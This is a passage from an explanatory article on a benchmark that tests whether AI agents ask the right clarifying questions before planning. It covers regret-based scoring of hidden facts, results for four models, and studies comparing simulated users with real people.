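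A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan has a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, capped at 1.

### The loss of the safest plan

The benchmark also gives each hidden fact a value, which a solver computes by comparing the problem with the fact and the problem without it. For each plan x, it takes the larger of the two losses, and then it finds the plan for which this is smallest:

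regret = minₓ max(loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact)

Suppose the dispatcher has only two plans. Plan A covers 100 km but brings the driver back at 11:00. Plan B covers 120 km and brings the driver back before 10:00. If the driver is free all morning, A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 0.2. If the driver has to be back by 10:00, A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0. Plan B is safer because its loss is at most 0.2, so the regret is 0.2.

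The value of information also depends on a probability. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the driver having to be back early. Plan A then has an expected loss of q, and plan B has an expected loss of 0.2 × (1 − q). A truthful answer removes the loss, so the value of asking is the smaller of these two expected losses.

| Probability of an early return | Better plan without asking | Value of asking | Regret |
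|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | A | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | B | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | B | 0.02 | 0.2 |

If asking a question lowers utility by 0.05, the agent should ask in the two middle rows and proceed in the others, but the regret is the same in all four rows. Regret is an upper limit on the value of asking whether the fact holds, because an average of two losses can't exceed the larger one. As long as the rest of the problem stays the same, a fact with zero regret is therefore not worth checking, however likely it is to hold, while a fact with positive regret may or may not be worth checking.

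A worst-case measure suits a benchmark because its designers can't say how often drivers have to be back early. The method of Dong and colleagues needs such a probability for every intent. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001) proposed choosing questions by regret when probabilities are unavailable. They score a question by its least helpful answer, which they admit may not always be appropriate. A question scores zero if one of its ten possible answers would settle nothing, even if the other nine would settle the plan.

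Regret also assumes that the agent chooses the safe plan. An agent that never considers an early return will choose plan A and lose 1, five times the regret. It could have avoided that loss without asking by choosing plan B.

A fact can change the best possible result without changing the best plan. In a candy-making task, the operator knows the current prices of two syrups, and both prices reduce the maximum profit. If the agent knows everything except the true price of glucose syrup, it calculates a maximum profit of $3,250 instead of $2,800, but the best recipe is the same, so learning that price has no value. The price of maltose does change the recipe, and planning without it gives a regret of 0.093.

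### Planning rides for two vehicles

A fact's value depends on what else the agent knows, so Tang and colleagues compute it both for an agent that has only the records and for one that has learned every other hidden fact. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The table shows three of this task's hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
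|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

With only the records, vehicle 1's early return deadline makes the shortest plan 35% longer. Once the other facts apply, it adds less than 1%, because they already rule out most of the plans that it would. The limit on ride times does not lengthen the shortest plan when only the records apply, because one of the shortest plans already respects it, but it makes the shortest plan 14% longer once the other facts apply.

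An agent that valued each question separately, using only the records, would therefore never ask about ride times. One-step lookahead had the same problem with Ana and Ben. Recalculating after each answer would help if the agent learned the other facts first.

The return time of vehicle 2 is a control, which the researchers call a twin. It has the same form as the fact about vehicle 1 and sounds just as important, but the same plan is best whether or not it is true. The benchmark has 235 hidden facts, of which 131 change the plan and 95 are controls. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds at the same rate, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the facts that change it.

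This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the labels apply to facts, while the agent has to choose questions. Before it asks, it doesn't know that vehicle 2 has to be back at 10:40. If the answer had been 9:00, the plan might have had to change, so the question could have been worth asking. Some tasks allow for several possible values of a fact, but most labels compare only the recorded value with the true one. A good agent would still have a reason to ask about vehicle 1 first if its draft plan kept that vehicle out late and left vehicle 2 with time to spare. But even an ideal agent would probably learn some of the controls.

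### Results for four models

Each model attempted every task once with the facts hidden and once with all of them given at the start. A language model calibrated on human replies played the operator.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 8.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| First plans that couldn't be carried out | 58% | 79% | 81% | 98% |
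| Loss of first plan, facts hidden | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Loss of first plan, facts given | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Plan-changing facts learned | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Control facts learned | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
| Loss after revisions | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

When the models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when the facts were hidden. Most of the loss therefore comes from missing information. The larger tasks are also hard to solve even with all the facts. On 17 of them, DeepSeek's first plans had an average loss of 0.59 under that condition.

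Learning half the facts is often not enough, because a single missed constraint can make a plan impossible. An agent with an independent 52% chance of learning each of three facts learns all three only one time in seven. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was optimal on 28% of tasks.

The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that change the plan and 32% to 41% of the controls. This preference is weak, and for a single model it could be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals overlap, running from 42% to 63% for plan-changing facts and from 30% to 53% for controls. The preference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the controls.

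The benchmark doesn't penalize questions, so it doesn't test whether an agent knows when to stop asking. An agent that still lacked facts gained nothing by stopping early, yet GPT-6.1 Sol asked only 3.3 questions on the easiest tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none on most tasks. The models asked too few questions and, as a separate fault, chose them poorly.

Choosing questions by value could help with the second fault. The agent could use its solver to make a plan from the records, then change one entry at a time, solve again, and ask first about the entries whose change would spoil the plan. Tang and colleagues suggest a regret-guided agent as a natural baseline, but they haven't tested one. It would have to estimate how likely each change is, or it would waste questions on unlikely ones. Changing one entry at a time would also miss the limit on ride times, because that limit matters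 only in combination with other facts and because the records have no entry for it. A quarter of the hidden facts add a constraint, and a solver can't test a constraint that the agent hasn't thought of.

### What people leave out of their answers

In the human study, 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts in routing or staffing, so the website gave them the hidden facts, checked each plan and offered hints about which fact a question concerned. The researchers compared the participants' 321 replies with those of a default simulator, a language model given the same facts and a single prompt.

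When people replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. Often they said only that the plan was wrong. The default simulator left out the fact in 7% of its replies. If an agent relies on two corrections, and each leaves out the fact independently, the agent never gets the fact in 18% of cases with people (0.43²) and 0.5% with the simulator (0.07²).

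The difference affected the results less than this suggests. With people, 7.6% of final plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 6.1% with the simulator. These rates may be close because the agent could ask more questions after a rejection. First plans were impossible less often with people (33%) than with the simulator (48%), perhaps because people answered some broad questions that the rules told them to refuse.

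The researchers then used the sessions to build the calibrated operator, which leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 11 measures, such as length, its replies are on average about twice as close to people's as the default simulator's are. The researchers compared this operator with people on final plans and found similar losses (0.100 and 0.117), but the benchmark's main score is for first plans. In a later test on 24 tasks, 16 of DeepSeek's first plans were impossible with the calibrated operator and 14 with the default one, which was already harsher than people. That test used a different solver and added checks on the operator's answers, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the 58% to 98% failure rates in the main results may overstate how often these agents would fail with real people.

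Other studies also find that simulated users differ from people, though the differences vary. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer service tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to be more cooperative and to give more details at once. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than with real people, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

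Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with real people. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Part of the gap on the first set of tasks is probably chance, because the researchers chose those tasks for their failures in the same five runs. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), and the simulator predicted its success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

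Simulators may also correct mistakes that real users don't notice or don't mind. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had agreed with something the user said, and had a GPT model write the user's next message. Where another model judged the user's claim to be wrong, the simulated user objected to the assistant's reply 58% of the time, even though this meant disputing its own claim, while real users objected 12% of the time. Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people did, but they objected even more often overall.

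These differences can distort a comparison between asking and acting. A simulated user who volunteers several details in reply to one question makes that question look more valuable than it would be with a person. Simulated corrections can make acting first look safer, which was also a concern with REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real users an important next step. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, instead of repeating every simulated test, and checking whether the same agents still perform best.
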